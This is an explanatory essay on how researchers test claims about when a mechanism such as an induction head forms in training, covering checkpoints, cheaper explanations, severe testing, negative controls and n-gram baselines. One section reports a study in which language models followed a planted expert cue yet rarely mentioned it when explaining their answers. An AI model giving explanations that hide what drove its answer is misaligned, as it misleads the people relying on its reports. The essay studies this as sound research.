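# Testing claims about when a mechanism emerges in training: cheaper explanations, controls and preregistration

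## What a claim about the timing of emergence says

An emergence claim is a claim that a named mechanism formed in a neural network at a stated point in training, or within a stated stretch of it. A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes in many small steps. A mechanism is an identifiable computation inside the network that produces a behaviour, such as a pair of components that together copy repeated text. The usual evidence for an emergence claim is a curve that stays flat for part of training and then climbs. A network without the mechanism can produce the same curve if it learned simple word statistics, if it improved at everything at once, or if the measuring procedure itself creates a jump. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with controls, which are comparisons where the claim and a rival explanation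 predict different results.

### Training, loss and checkpoints

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Trott's *How a model got its weights* uses the opening "I like my coffee with cream and", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "sugar". The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats. A p of one half gives a loss of about 0.7 nats, and a p of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, computes how the average loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers that average.

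A loss curve plots a model's average loss against the amount of training, and it usually slopes down smoothly. Trott points out that each point on the curve averages over many predictions, so the curve doesn't show separately the abilities that arrive at different times. A model can learn arithmetic quite suddenly without any visible change in the curve. To see such events, researchers need to run narrower tests on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

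Researchers time emergence using checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training. Pythia, a family of openly published models, has 154 checkpoints for each model size, from the random starting weights to the weights after 300 billion tokens of text (Xu 2026, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*). A researcher runs the same test on each checkpoint and plots the scores in order. The onset is the step or token count at which the score meets a stated rule for emergence, such as being the first above a threshold.

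Training also involves chance, because the starting weights are random and often the order of the data is too. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and runs that differ only in their seed are repeats of the same experiment. An emergence time measured in a single run may not hold for other runs.

### Looking inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes their main parts. For every position in the text, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each component reads from this list and adds its output to it. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head computes a query for the current position and a key for each position it can draw on, multiplies query by key to get a score, and turns the scores into weights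 that sum to one. It then adds information from those positions to the current one, in proportion to the weights. Saying that a head attends to a token means only that the token gets a large weight. MLP layers transform each position separately, and a final matrix, the readout, turns the last list of numbers into scores for the next token.

Researchers can measure the attention weights themselves, or they can train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test use more directly, researchers ablate a component, which means removing it or replacing its output with zero or an average, and check what the model can no longer do. Almost any damage hurts a model somewhat, so they need to compare the effect with that of removing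 randomly chosen components of the same kind.

Trott describes a small study that combines these steps. He and a co-author asked when Pythia models begin to distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared the similarity of the models' internal representations with human judgements of relatedness, and found a fairly sharp turn near step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. In one layer of the smallest model, two of the four attention heads began to attend from "lamb" to the word that settled its meaning as performance improved. The researchers then removed heads of this kind at every checkpoint. This reduced performance more than removing random heads did, but made no difference before the models had the ability. The removal never eliminated the ability, and came least close to doing so in the larger models, where several heads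 had overlapping functions.

### Why researchers want dates

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI research spends too much effort on patching finished models and too little on how training produced them. They name three abilities that a science of training should provide, in order of difficulty: predicting a model's properties before the run is over, intervening when a run is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces a desired property. Intervening depends heavily on timing. If a model is starting to memorise private text, its developers can still change the data to stop it, but only before the memorisation is established.

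Knowing when a mechanism forms also helps to explain capabilities. A mechanism that forms after an ability has appeared cannot have first produced it, while one that forms just before the ability, or together with it, may have. Timing also matters for evaluation. Barez and colleagues point out that if a capability can arrive within a short stretch of training, a clean test result on an intermediate checkpoint offers limited assurance about the final model.

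Another hope is that, where a mechanism forms before the behaviour it supports, someone watching the mechanism could get warning of an unwanted ability before any behavioural test detects it. Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all the evidence for this is retrospective. Researchers took a finished model, identified the mechanism, and traced it back through saved checkpoints. Someone watching a live run has no finished model to work from, and an alarm that responds to something other than the mechanism would be worse than no alarm.

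### The induction head

Biderman and colleagues count induction heads among the successes of studying models throughout training, and call them arguably the most studied mechanism in large language models. An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the same text. If a story mentions "Tamsin Orr" once and reaches the word "Tamsin" again some pages later, the head raises the probability of "Orr". More generally, when the text runs A B … A, the head predicts B, whatever A and B are. A table of common word pairs could not do this for a name that never appeared in the training data.

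The mechanism requires two attention heads in different layers. At the first B, a previous-token head in the earlier layer attends one position back, to A, and adds information about A to the residual stream at B. At the second A, the induction head forms a query that matches the keys of positions preceded by A, so it attends to the first B. It copies the identity of B to the current position, and the readout gives B a higher score as the next token.

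The earlier head is necessary because an attention score depends only on the current position and the position it is compared with. In the first layer, the key at B contains only B, so a single head cannot search for "the token that followed A". A standard transformer with one layer therefore cannot form the mechanism. The order of events in training fits this account. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) tracked two Pythia models in which the previous-token score jumped from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, and induction behaviour followed within the same window.

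*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads in large models by behaviour, because nobody could read the circuit off the weights. Its test is a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the score of the token it attends to (copying). In ordinary prose, a simpler head that attends to any earlier word likely to come next would often pick the right one by luck. Random tokens have no likely successors, so only a head that uses the repetition can score well.

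The definition doesn't fully specify "the mechanism", since two different mechanisms can pass the behavioural test. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 produces the same behaviour differently, with the earlier head finding the previous A and passing on its position, and the later head attending to the position after it.

### What happened between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, at successive points in training. They wanted to explain in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because it has more context. They scored it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the later token's advantage was less than 0.15 nats. In a narrow window, from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the advantage grew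 to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in both small and large models. With an advantage of 0.4 nats, a model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as near its start.

Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump there, its only non-convex part. One-layer models, which cannot form these heads, had no bump in their loss curves and gained little in-context learning.

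Two changes occurring at the same time in training is weak evidence that one caused the other. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" adds several other kinds of evidence. One experiment changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it, in proportions set during training. This "smeared key" does the job of the previous-token head. With it, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before. Another experiment removed heads one at a time from small models, at many checkpoints. In those made only of attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads.

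The remaining arguments concern how far the result extends. In the smallest models, the authors could trace the computation in the weights. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that pass the random-token test and also do more abstract things. One attends to the matching word across English, French and German sentences. Another attends to earlier lines that follow the same template, putting about 65% of its attention on the correct ones. The curves for large models also resemble those for small ones, which suggests a common mechanism but does not test for one.

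The authors made two checks on the coincidence. They trained some small models on a second dataset, of internet books only, and saw the same transition. They also looked for a scheduled change in training that could have caused all the changes at once, and concluded that there was none. That conclusion is less certain because, according to their technical notes, the transition in the small models came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, was still increasing over the first 1.5 billion. The smeared-key runs partly address this concern, since they followed the same schedule as their comparison models but changed at a different time. There was only one run per model, and all models on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order.

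For large models the case is mainly correlational, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. They had no ablations at that scale and about 15 checkpoints per model, against 200 for the small ones. The step count doubled from each checkpoint to the next. In models with a constant batch size, this puts checkpoints at 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so a window from 2.5 to 5 billion contains only one. At that resolution, almost any two early changes would seem to happen together. Olsson and colleagues also raise the possibility of a common cause. The models may have learned at this time to combine layers in general, with induction heads as one of several results. Later researchers have intervened on the training data to find out what makes the heads form, as in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026).

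### Four parts that can fail separately

An emergence claim of this kind has four parts: the mechanism exists, it formed at the stated time, the measurement is specific to it, and it causes the behaviour that appeared. Evidence for one part is often poor evidence for the others.

A proposed mechanism may not exist even when the data look orderly. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that individual neurons in BERT, an earlier language model, can seem to encode simple concepts. Biderman and colleagues cite this as a warning, because the apparent concepts reflected the geometry of the model's representations and the narrow datasets used to inspect them. Someone could follow such a neuron through training and get a repeatable date for it, but the date would mark the onset of something other than a mechanism for that concept.

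Grokking is the standard example of a real mechanism being given the wrong date. A network fits its training examples early but generalises only much later, and suddenly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113 on 30% of all possible pairs. Accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low, then rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 passes through the data. They worked out the algorithm, which represents numbers as rotations around a circle at a few key frequencies, and measured the loss with only those frequencies kept and with only those removed. Both measures changed steadily well before the jump in accuracy. The general method had already formed by then, so test accuracy would have dated it too late. The jump came during a later clean-up, while weight decay, a pressure towards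 small weights, removed the memorised answers.

A claim about when a model becomes capable of induction is different from a claim about when a particular induction head forms. Xu tracked three models of about a billion active parameters and found that the set of heads doing induction when the ability first appeared overlapped the final set by only about a third, because some early heads had dropped out and others had joined. The heads' location also varies with the seed. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), induction heads appeared in twelve different places across three runs of the same baseline model, and none of those places was common to all three runs. A date for the ability can also be only an upper limit. Xu first detects induction in one model, OLMoE, at 20 billion tokens, which is the earliest checkpoint its developers published.

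A measurement meant to detect one mechanism may also respond to a related one. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples. The two groups hardly overlap. In seven of twelve models, no head was in the top 2% for both. Yet in most of the models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and many had been induction heads earlier in training. A fairly high induction score is therefore not enough to tell which kind of head one has found.

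In the same study, Yin and Steinhardt found that the causal claim failed for few-shot learning, one meaning of in-context learning, where a model sees ten worked examples in its prompt and must answer an eleventh. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy, but in models above a billion parameters, removing only those that did not also rank high as function vector heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. The 2022 result largely holds on its own measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In the larger models, removing induction heads harmed that measure more than removing function vector heads did. Induction heads exist and form early, but they explain a narrower behaviour than the name "in-context learning" suggests.

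A causal role can also be temporary. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied neurons in image classifiers that respond mainly to one class of object. In the early and middle layers, these neurons become common in the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then become rarer. Removing them from a finished network does less harm than removing random neurons. But suppressing them from the start of training made the final network clearly worse, while starting the suppression at the sixth epoch did not. Whether these neurons "cause" accuracy therefore depends on whether the question is about the trained network or about its training.

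Researchers need not assert all four parts. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports on heads in the model OLMo-2 that fetch information from earlier in a long text. Their number stayed near 100 for the first 2,014 billion tokens and then rose about three and a half times. This steep rise was measured over 45 checkpoints, all from one run, and the paper presents its abruptness as an observation that may depend on that run's data and learning-rate schedule. The paper also reports that a second internal quantity fell as the number of heads rose, but makes no claim about which change caused the other.

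## What makes an explanation cheaper and a control informative

When a model's copying score suddenly rises, the cause could be a new induction head or general improvement. General improvement is the more plausible explanation before further testing, because models get better at almost everything during training.

### Cheaper explanations

A cheaper explanation accounts for a measurement using only processes already known to occur in training, without the claimed mechanism. For example, language models learn which words are common and which tend to occur together, and their average loss falls. Researchers can propose these processes as explanations without first showing that they occurred in a particular run, because it would be surprising if they hadn't. They can't assume the claimed mechanism in the same way, because the study is trying to find out whether it exists in the model.

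A cheaper explanation can have more parts than its rival if each part is ordinary. For example, it might say that the loss fell, that the model learned some common word pairs, and that the checkpoints were too far apart to show a gradual rise. "One neuron switched on at step 1,000" is simpler, but it isn't cheap without separate evidence for such a neuron.

The distinction is old. Newton's first rule of reasoning admits only causes that are "both true and sufficient to explain their phenomena" (1687 wording, quoted in the University of Pittsburgh's *Newton's Regulae Philosophandi*). It later became known as the *vera causa* (true cause) principle. John Stuart Mill's *Logic* (1843) interprets it as requiring that a proposed cause can be proved by evidence other than the phenomenon it explains.

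A cheaper explanation names a cause that is true in Newton's sense, meaning that it is already known to exist, but that cause may not be sufficient. Someone who attributes a jump to general improvement still has to show that the improvement was large enough and came at the right time. General improvement certainly occurred in the runs that Olsson and colleagues studied, but by itself it doesn't explain why in-context learning grew mostly in one narrow window. Whether an explanation is cheap also depends on what researchers already know. Induction heads are now so well documented that they are a fairly cheap explanation for copying in a new model, but they weren't before anyone had traced one in a network's weights.

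A cheaper explanation also has to name a specific process, so that researchers can work out what else that process would produce. Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), a book on the philosophy of statistics, considers a sceptic who answers every result with "something else other than H actually explains the data" and never says what that something is. The sceptic can give this reply whether or not the hypothesis H is true, so anyone who accepted it could never find out that a claim was right.

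Researchers can sometimes design an experiment to rule out a rival explanation. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a language model retains through training, edits the training text to weaken the evidence for one rule. The edit replaces single pronoun tokens in place, and a built-in check requires the edited text to have the same number of tokens as the original and to match it byte for byte everywhere else. The models trained on the two texts therefore get the same amount of data, so a shortage of data can't explain a difference between them.

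### Why beating chance is not enough

A null hypothesis is usually the hypothesis that only chance produced a pattern. A substantive alternative is that something real produced it, but not the claimed mechanism. Nearly all cheaper explanations are substantive alternatives, and standard significance tests don't address them.

A researcher might shuffle the order of scores from 154 checkpoints 10,000 times and never get a climb as steep as the real one. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance were at work, would be tiny. The test would rule out chance, but scores for the model's skill at closing brackets, or for nearly anything else that training steadily changes, would pass it too. Collecting more data doesn't help, because with enough test prompts even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Comparisons with untrained networks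 rule out more than shuffling does, but they can't separate the mechanism from everything else that training adds.

In 1978 the psychologist Paul Meehl complained that his colleagues in the "soft" areas supported their theories almost entirely by refuting null hypotheses. Mayo agrees that this inference is bad but doesn't blame the tests. Ronald Fisher, who founded modern significance testing, didn't allow researchers to jump from a genuine statistical effect to their explanation of it. In his fertiliser trials the effect and the explanation were close. If the fertiliser did nothing, a well-run trial would not regularly show higher yields, so a significant increase was good evidence that the fertiliser worked. Mayo generalises this into a condition that the test should not regularly reject the null if the research claim is false. A test on a training curve fails that condition badly, because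 the score would probably rise even without the mechanism.

### Severity

Mayo calls the missing property severity, a term she takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. A claim passes a severe test if the data fit it and if, with high probability, it would not have passed so well had it been false. A rising curve fits an emergence claim but does little to show that the claim would have done worse had it been false.

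Her example of a test with almost no severity is the original test of a Duke University model meant to predict how cancer patients would respond to chemotherapy. According to a student who raised concerns, the model's developers kept only the samples it predicted best, dropping more than half of the originals. The reported accuracy was impressive, but it would have been whether or not the model worked. When researchers elsewhere kept the test data separate, the model's predictions were no better than chance.

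Popper measured severity differently. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, gives Popper's measure as the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge, divided by its probability given background knowledge alone. Popper wanted the second probability to be well below one half, so that the evidence would surprise someone who did not hold the hypothesis. He also wanted crucial tests, in which the hypothesis and an accepted rival predict conflicting results. For emergence claims, the cheaper explanations are part of the background knowledge. They make a jump in the curve unsurprising, so the jump is a weak test on Popper's measure too.

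Popper's measure depends only on the logical relation between hypothesis, evidence and background knowledge, while Mayo's also depends on how the researchers got their result, including any search through the data. Rubin argues that this difference affects what preregistration can achieve.

### How far a result should move belief

The likelihood ratio roughly measures how much a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the odds before the result by this ratio gives the odds after it.

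Suppose the claim is that certain induction heads formed at step 1,000, and the rival explanation is general improvement. A jump in the copying score has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if the rival is true. The ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so if the two were equally likely beforehand, seeing the jump raises the probability of the claim from 50% to about 53%. A flat curve would have been more informative, because the ratio would have been 0.1/0.2 and the probability would have dropped to about 33%.

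Now suppose the researchers remove those heads and find that copying suffers more than when they remove random heads. This result has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if the rival explanation is true. It therefore raises the odds of the claim ninefold, and someone who thought the claim was 50% likely should now think it 90% likely. Repeating the original measurement provides less evidence. Ten seeds that all show the jump multiply the odds by about 3.2 if each counts as independent evidence, and they usually count for less, because a rival that produces the jump in one run will tend to produce it in the next.

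These figures assume only two possible explanations. Suppose there were a third, perhaps a different kind of head that also copies text, and each had a starting probability of one third. If the third explanation also gives the ablation result a probability of 0.9, the claim rises only to 47%. The experiment nearly rules out general improvement but does not distinguish the claim from the third explanation.

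Mayo's later article *Severe Testing* (2025) calls the mistake of overlooking this "non-exhaustive contrastivism". In an example she discusses, one hypothesis is that 90% of swans are white and the other is that all swans are black. A single white swan refutes the second, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the first is infinite. But nobody has tested 90% against 30%, or any other percentage.

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* is a real case with a similar gap. This 2025 study gives words one token for use in scene descriptions and another for use in speech, and measures the gain in predicting the spoken word when the matching scene token is present. The cheaper explanation is that the model has memorised which tokens often occur together. To test this, the researchers counted how often each pair appeared in the same 512-token chunk of training text, and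 checked at every checkpoint how well the logarithm of that count predicted each word's gain. In transformers, co-occurrence accounted for the early gains, but later gains diverged from it. In LSTMs, an older kind of network, the gains were small and followed co-occurrence more and more closely.

The researchers conclude that transformers come to rely on richer features. The result is strong evidence against a linear relation with raw co-occurrence, but weaker evidence against other surface statistics, such as the order of the two tokens or the distance between them, because a count over 512 tokens does not measure either.

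Mayo's second objection to relying on likelihood ratios is that researchers commonly use them without accounting for how the result was selected. The 0.1 in the ablation example applies to heads chosen in advance. If a researcher tries twenty independent sets of heads and reports whichever one passes, the chance of at least one pass under the rival is about 88%, and the ratio falls from nine to little more than one. A Bayesian can do this calculation, but only if they know there were twenty attempts.

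### Negative controls

Epidemiologists often can't run experiments, so they have developed comparisons that expose bias. In 2010 Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen set out a general framework for negative controls. A negative control outcome is one that the suspected bias would affect but the supposed cause could not. A negative control exposure shares the suspected bias but has no causal path to the outcome of interest.

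Influenza vaccination is a well-known example. Older people who get vaccinated die less often in winter than those who don't, but they may have been healthier to begin with. Researchers looked at deaths before the influenza season, when the vaccine had nothing to protect against. The vaccinated group died much less often then too, so at least part of the winter difference came from who chose to be vaccinated.

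The same idea applies to training. If the claim is that induction heads caused the loss on repeated names to fall, a possible negative control outcome is the loss on names appearing for the first time. General improvement should lower both losses, but an induction head has no earlier occurrence of a first-time name to copy from. If both losses fall together by the same amount, the fall on repeated names is weak evidence for the heads. Removing random heads, as Trott and his co-author did, works as a negative control exposure because it causes the same general damage as removing the suspected heads, without removing the supposed mechanism.

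A negative control is useful only to the extent that it shares the bias suspected in the main result. *Negative controls*, a review of their pitfalls, notes that a control can show an effect because of a bias that doesn't affect the main result, or show none because two opposing biases cancel out. First-time names could fail in the second way if they became rarer in the test texts, and so harder to predict, just as the model improved. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper, therefore asks researchers to specify the bias's source and expected direction beforehand. It also distinguishes detecting a bias from correcting for it. Subtracting the control's effect from the main effect is a correction, and it makes sense only if the bias is about equally strong in both.

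### *What Would Falsify It?*

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applies this reasoning to measurements inside a network. It covers finished models, not training, but its procedure works for any claim that a network uses a particular piece of information.

The question is whether a language model, when asked to explain an answer, draws on what actually caused the answer. Eftekharizadeh supplied the cause by adding a sentence to each multiple-choice question saying that a domain expert had concluded in favour of a particular option, always a wrong one. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the expert. The models may not have used the cue when writing their explanations, or they may have used it without mentioning it, and reading more explanations wouldn't show which.

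Under the proposed standard, researchers compare every favourable measurement with a null built for the variable being tested. The null leaves out the variable's identity, here the information about which option the cue named. It matches the nuisance features, which are any other features that could produce the measurement, as closely as the construction allows. Researchers then audit and report whatever they could not match. The evidence for the claim is the measured effect minus the null's effect.

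Eftekharizadeh's results show why the subtraction is necessary. Copying internal activity from the pass that produced the answer into the pass that produced the explanation moved the explanation's next-token probabilities by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. Copying activity from a run with a different cue moved them by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting foreign activity, some of it at the wrong positions in the text, rather than from carrying over information about the cue. With the positions corrected, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

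Eftekharizadeh fitted directions in the residual stream, meaning patterns across its numbers, that captured the difference between one cue and another. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions accounted for about 95% of the variation in new examples, so the information was clearly present. Erasing it moved the explanation's next-token probabilities by 0.0028 on the same scale. This effect was small, but it was the largest of its kind in the study, and its interval excluded zero.

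There were two null directions, each with three random versions. One was a random direction with the same overall geometry as the model's activity. The other came from the same fitting procedure as the real direction, after scrambling the labels that recorded which option each cue had named.

| Direction erased | Effect in the three versions | Real effect minus this effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random, matched on geometry | −0.0010, −0.0003, −0.0007 | 0.0038, 0.0032, 0.0035 |
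| Fitted to scrambled labels | 0.0018, 0.0022, 0.0017 | 0.0011, 0.0007, 0.0011 |

The real direction clearly beat the random one in all three versions. A researcher who had used only that common comparison would have concluded that the model's explanations used the cue. But the scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, and the rule set in advance required a null direction to reproduce reliably less than half, so Eftekharizadeh rejected the claim of specificity. This rule was much stricter than the usual test for a difference, and even the geometry-matched random direction met it in only one of the three versions.

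The audit also matters here because erasing a direction removes the activity that lies along it, and that amount varies even though all the directions had the same length. The scrambled directions removed roughly as much as the real one, so larger edits don't explain the large effect of the scrambled null. The random directions removed about 1.9 times as much, which makes that comparison harder to interpret. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, one measurement passed every preset criterion, but the audit found that the real edit was about three times as large as the scrambled one and twelve times as large as the random one. Eftekharizadeh reports this result as a pass that doesn't establish the causal claim.

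The scrambled control may be too strict. The procedure fitted the scrambled direction to the same differences between cued states as the real one, so the scrambled direction could still lie in the part of the network's activity where the cues differ. Erasing it might remove some genuine information about the cue. Scrambling also changed which options the procedure compared. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges this second problem and calls the comparison a stress test, not an isolation of the cue's identity. The comparison does show firmly that most of the effect didn't depend on having the right labels.

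### What a failed control permits

Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a claim that fails its control is "not established". The failure doesn't show that the model ignores the cue, because the model could use it through another layer, a nonlinear code, or untested components.

Defenders of a claim could keep it alive indefinitely this way, by blaming each failure on the choice of layer or method and trying another. Eftekharizadeh partly addresses this by fixing each method before the final test and running it once. Trying one method after another until one passes is a search, and the eventual success is not evidence for the claim. If each of twenty independent attempts has a one-in-twenty chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

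This prevents researchers from establishing a claim through persistence alone, but it doesn't give them a reason to abandon one. Repeated failures can provide that reason. Suppose a test has a 50% chance of failing if the claim is true, since the researchers may have looked in the wrong place, and a 90% chance if it is false. One failure is weak evidence, lowering the claim's probability from 50% to about 36%, but five independent failures lower it to about 5%.

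A single negative result can also be evidence against a claim, rather than just leave it unestablished, if the test was sensitive. Mayo applies severity to negative results as well as positive ones, so if a test would very probably have detected an effect of a certain size and did not, that is evidence that the effect is smaller. Eftekharizadeh's copying experiment does not rule out a cue-specific effect of about 2% of the natural one, but it refutes a claim of 10% by that route and in that model.

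The mild verdict therefore suits claims that a network uses some information somewhere. Emergence claims are usually more specific, naming a set of heads, a behaviour and a stretch of training, so a failed control can count directly against them. If removing the named heads at the stated step leaves the behaviour intact, either the claim is wrong or other heads are doing the same job, as seems to happen in the larger models Trott studied. If a defender of the claim names those other heads, researchers can test the explanation by removing them too. A defender who says only that other heads must exist is relying on an unnamed cause, as a sceptic does in saying that "something else" explains a result.

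## Surface token statistics

A model can pass many tests of grammar or meaning using only surface token statistics, such as word frequencies and common word pairs, and it can learn these statistics quite suddenly. When a score on such a test starts to rise, they are the first simpler explanation to consider.

### Prediction by counting

An n-gram is a run of n tokens. An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting how often each candidate followed the previous n − 1 tokens in a body of text. Suppose the whole text is "The dog barks. The dogs bark. The dog sleeps. The dogs bark.", which has sixteen tokens if each word and full stop counts as one.

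A unigram model (n = 1) uses only overall frequency, so it gives "bark" a probability of 2/16 and "barks" 1/16, whatever came before. A bigram model (n = 2) predicts from the previous token. "Dog" occurs twice, once before "barks" and once before "sleeps", so after "dog" the model gives "barks" a probability of 1/2 and "bark" a probability of 0. After "dogs", it gives "bark" a probability of 1.

A researcher might test for subject-verb agreement by checking whether a model scores "the dog barks" above "the dog bark", and "the dogs bark" above "the dogs barks". The bigram model gets both right, though it has no representation of subjects, verbs or number. It fails on "The dogs near the dog", where the next word should be "bark", because it uses only the last word. It also fails on "The cat", for which it has no counts. N-gram models usually back off to a shorter n-gram in such cases. A common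 scheme, Stupid Backoff, multiplies the shorter n-gram's frequency by 0.4. This gives "bark" a score of 0.05 and "barks" 0.025, so the wrong verb ranks higher.

### Grammar tests that counts can pass

BLiMP, a widely used benchmark, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is acceptable English and the other breaks a rule, and a model passes if it assigns the acceptable one a higher probability. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small model on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP throughout training. The model favoured the acceptable sentences from early on in 34 sets, but in 24 others it favoured the unacceptable ones early, and in most of those it never recovered.

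They suggest that bigram counts decided the direction. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is acceptable and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, but in a large corpus of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating". A model that uses only bigram counts has a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of about 1,351 on the good sentence and 96 on the bad one. The trained model made the same mistake on this set as a whole.

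The researchers judged that counts of two-word, or occasionally three-word, sequences favoured the correct sentence in all 30 of the early-correct sets that they could judge, and the wrong sentence in 12 of 14 early-wrong sets. They already knew how the model had behaved on each set, and had not yet built a bigram model to check their judgements. If their judgements are right, much of the model's early success on BLiMP is not evidence that it had learned grammar.

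Counts work less well on other tests. *BLiMPPI* (2026) covers polarity items in many languages. These are words like "ever" that normally need a negation or a question nearby. N-gram models averaged 63.2% on it, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers therefore need to measure how well an n-gram model does on their own test before they interpret a network's score.

### N-gram phases in training

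N-gram counts in the training data can also produce an onset. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints from three architectures: transformers, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). They compared each checkpoint's log-probabilities for tens of thousands of words in natural sentences with n-gram probabilities from the model's training corpus. In every model family, the predictions first most closely resembled unigram predictions, then bigram predictions, and so on up to 5-grams. When the three architectures trained on the same text in the same order, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards.

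Earlier work found the same sequence in transformers. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models and examined the text they generated. At step 100, 99.8% of the output tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first".

If bigram counts are enough to pass a test, a model's score on that test may jump when the model enters its bigram phase. The jump would come at about the same step in every seed and would also appear in similar models.

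Michaelov and colleagues also tried to predict each word's log-probability from three quantities: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. Together these explained up to 98% of the variance for the best-fitting model, at a peak early in training when predictions depended mostly on word frequency. The share explained then declined, but after the first steps of training it never fell below half, even in the largest models.

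This does not rule out mechanisms that matter on few tokens. Suppose a mechanism affects one word in a hundred and makes it twenty times as probable, a gain of 3 nats. If log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 2.5 nats across words, the mechanism accounts for only about 1.4% of the variance. Michaelov and colleagues also used single sentences with no capital letters after the first word. This excludes nearly all names, including the kind of repeated name on which an induction head is most useful. The correlation does not show that models work by counting either, because a model that used grammar would also tend to favour the words that usually come next.

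A more direct test uses text generated from a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before. A network that relies on bigrams should predict this text well, and one that has started to use longer context should do worse, because the longer context is meaningless. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Pythia in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. They think the later fall came from in-context learning, as the models picked up the bigram statistics from the text in front of them. On this evidence, Pythia was already relying less on bigrams before its induction heads formed.

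### Four controls

The most direct control is an n-gram baseline. The researcher recovers the exact tokens that the network was trained on up to a given checkpoint, counts the n-grams in them, and scores the resulting n-gram model on the same test items with the same scoring rule. Using the exact tokens matters most for rare words, which may not have occurred by step 1,000. If the n-gram model passes, the test can't show whether the network uses the proposed mechanism or only n-gram statistics.

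If a model built from n-gram counts fails to reproduce the behavior, that rules out only counts of that length. The network could still be using pairs of words with a gap between them, or learning that certain words behave alike. Manna and colleagues expect networks to learn such word categories early and use them where counts are missing. Researchers can also train a second network on shuffled text, which leaves it little to learn except word frequencies.

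The baseline is a poor guide to when a network learns a bigram, because an n-gram model records a bigram the first time it occurs, while a network needs many updates to learn it. If the baseline passes the test from step 50 and the network from step 1,000, the network may still have learned only the bigram, but more slowly. Artificial bigram text like that of Belrose and colleagues helps because it shows when the network itself relies on bigrams.

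A different control pairs conflict items, where the surface cue and the rule give different answers, with agree items, where they give the same one. In the example with dogs, "The dogs near the dog" is a conflict item, and "The dog near the dog" is an agree item. Each strategy produces its own pattern of scores:

| What the model does | Conflict items | Agree items |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | High | High |
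| Follows the surface cue | Low | High |
| Always gives the answer opposite to the cue | High | Low |
| Guesses | About half | About half |

Researchers need both kinds of item, because a high score on conflict items alone could come from a bias towards the less common answer.

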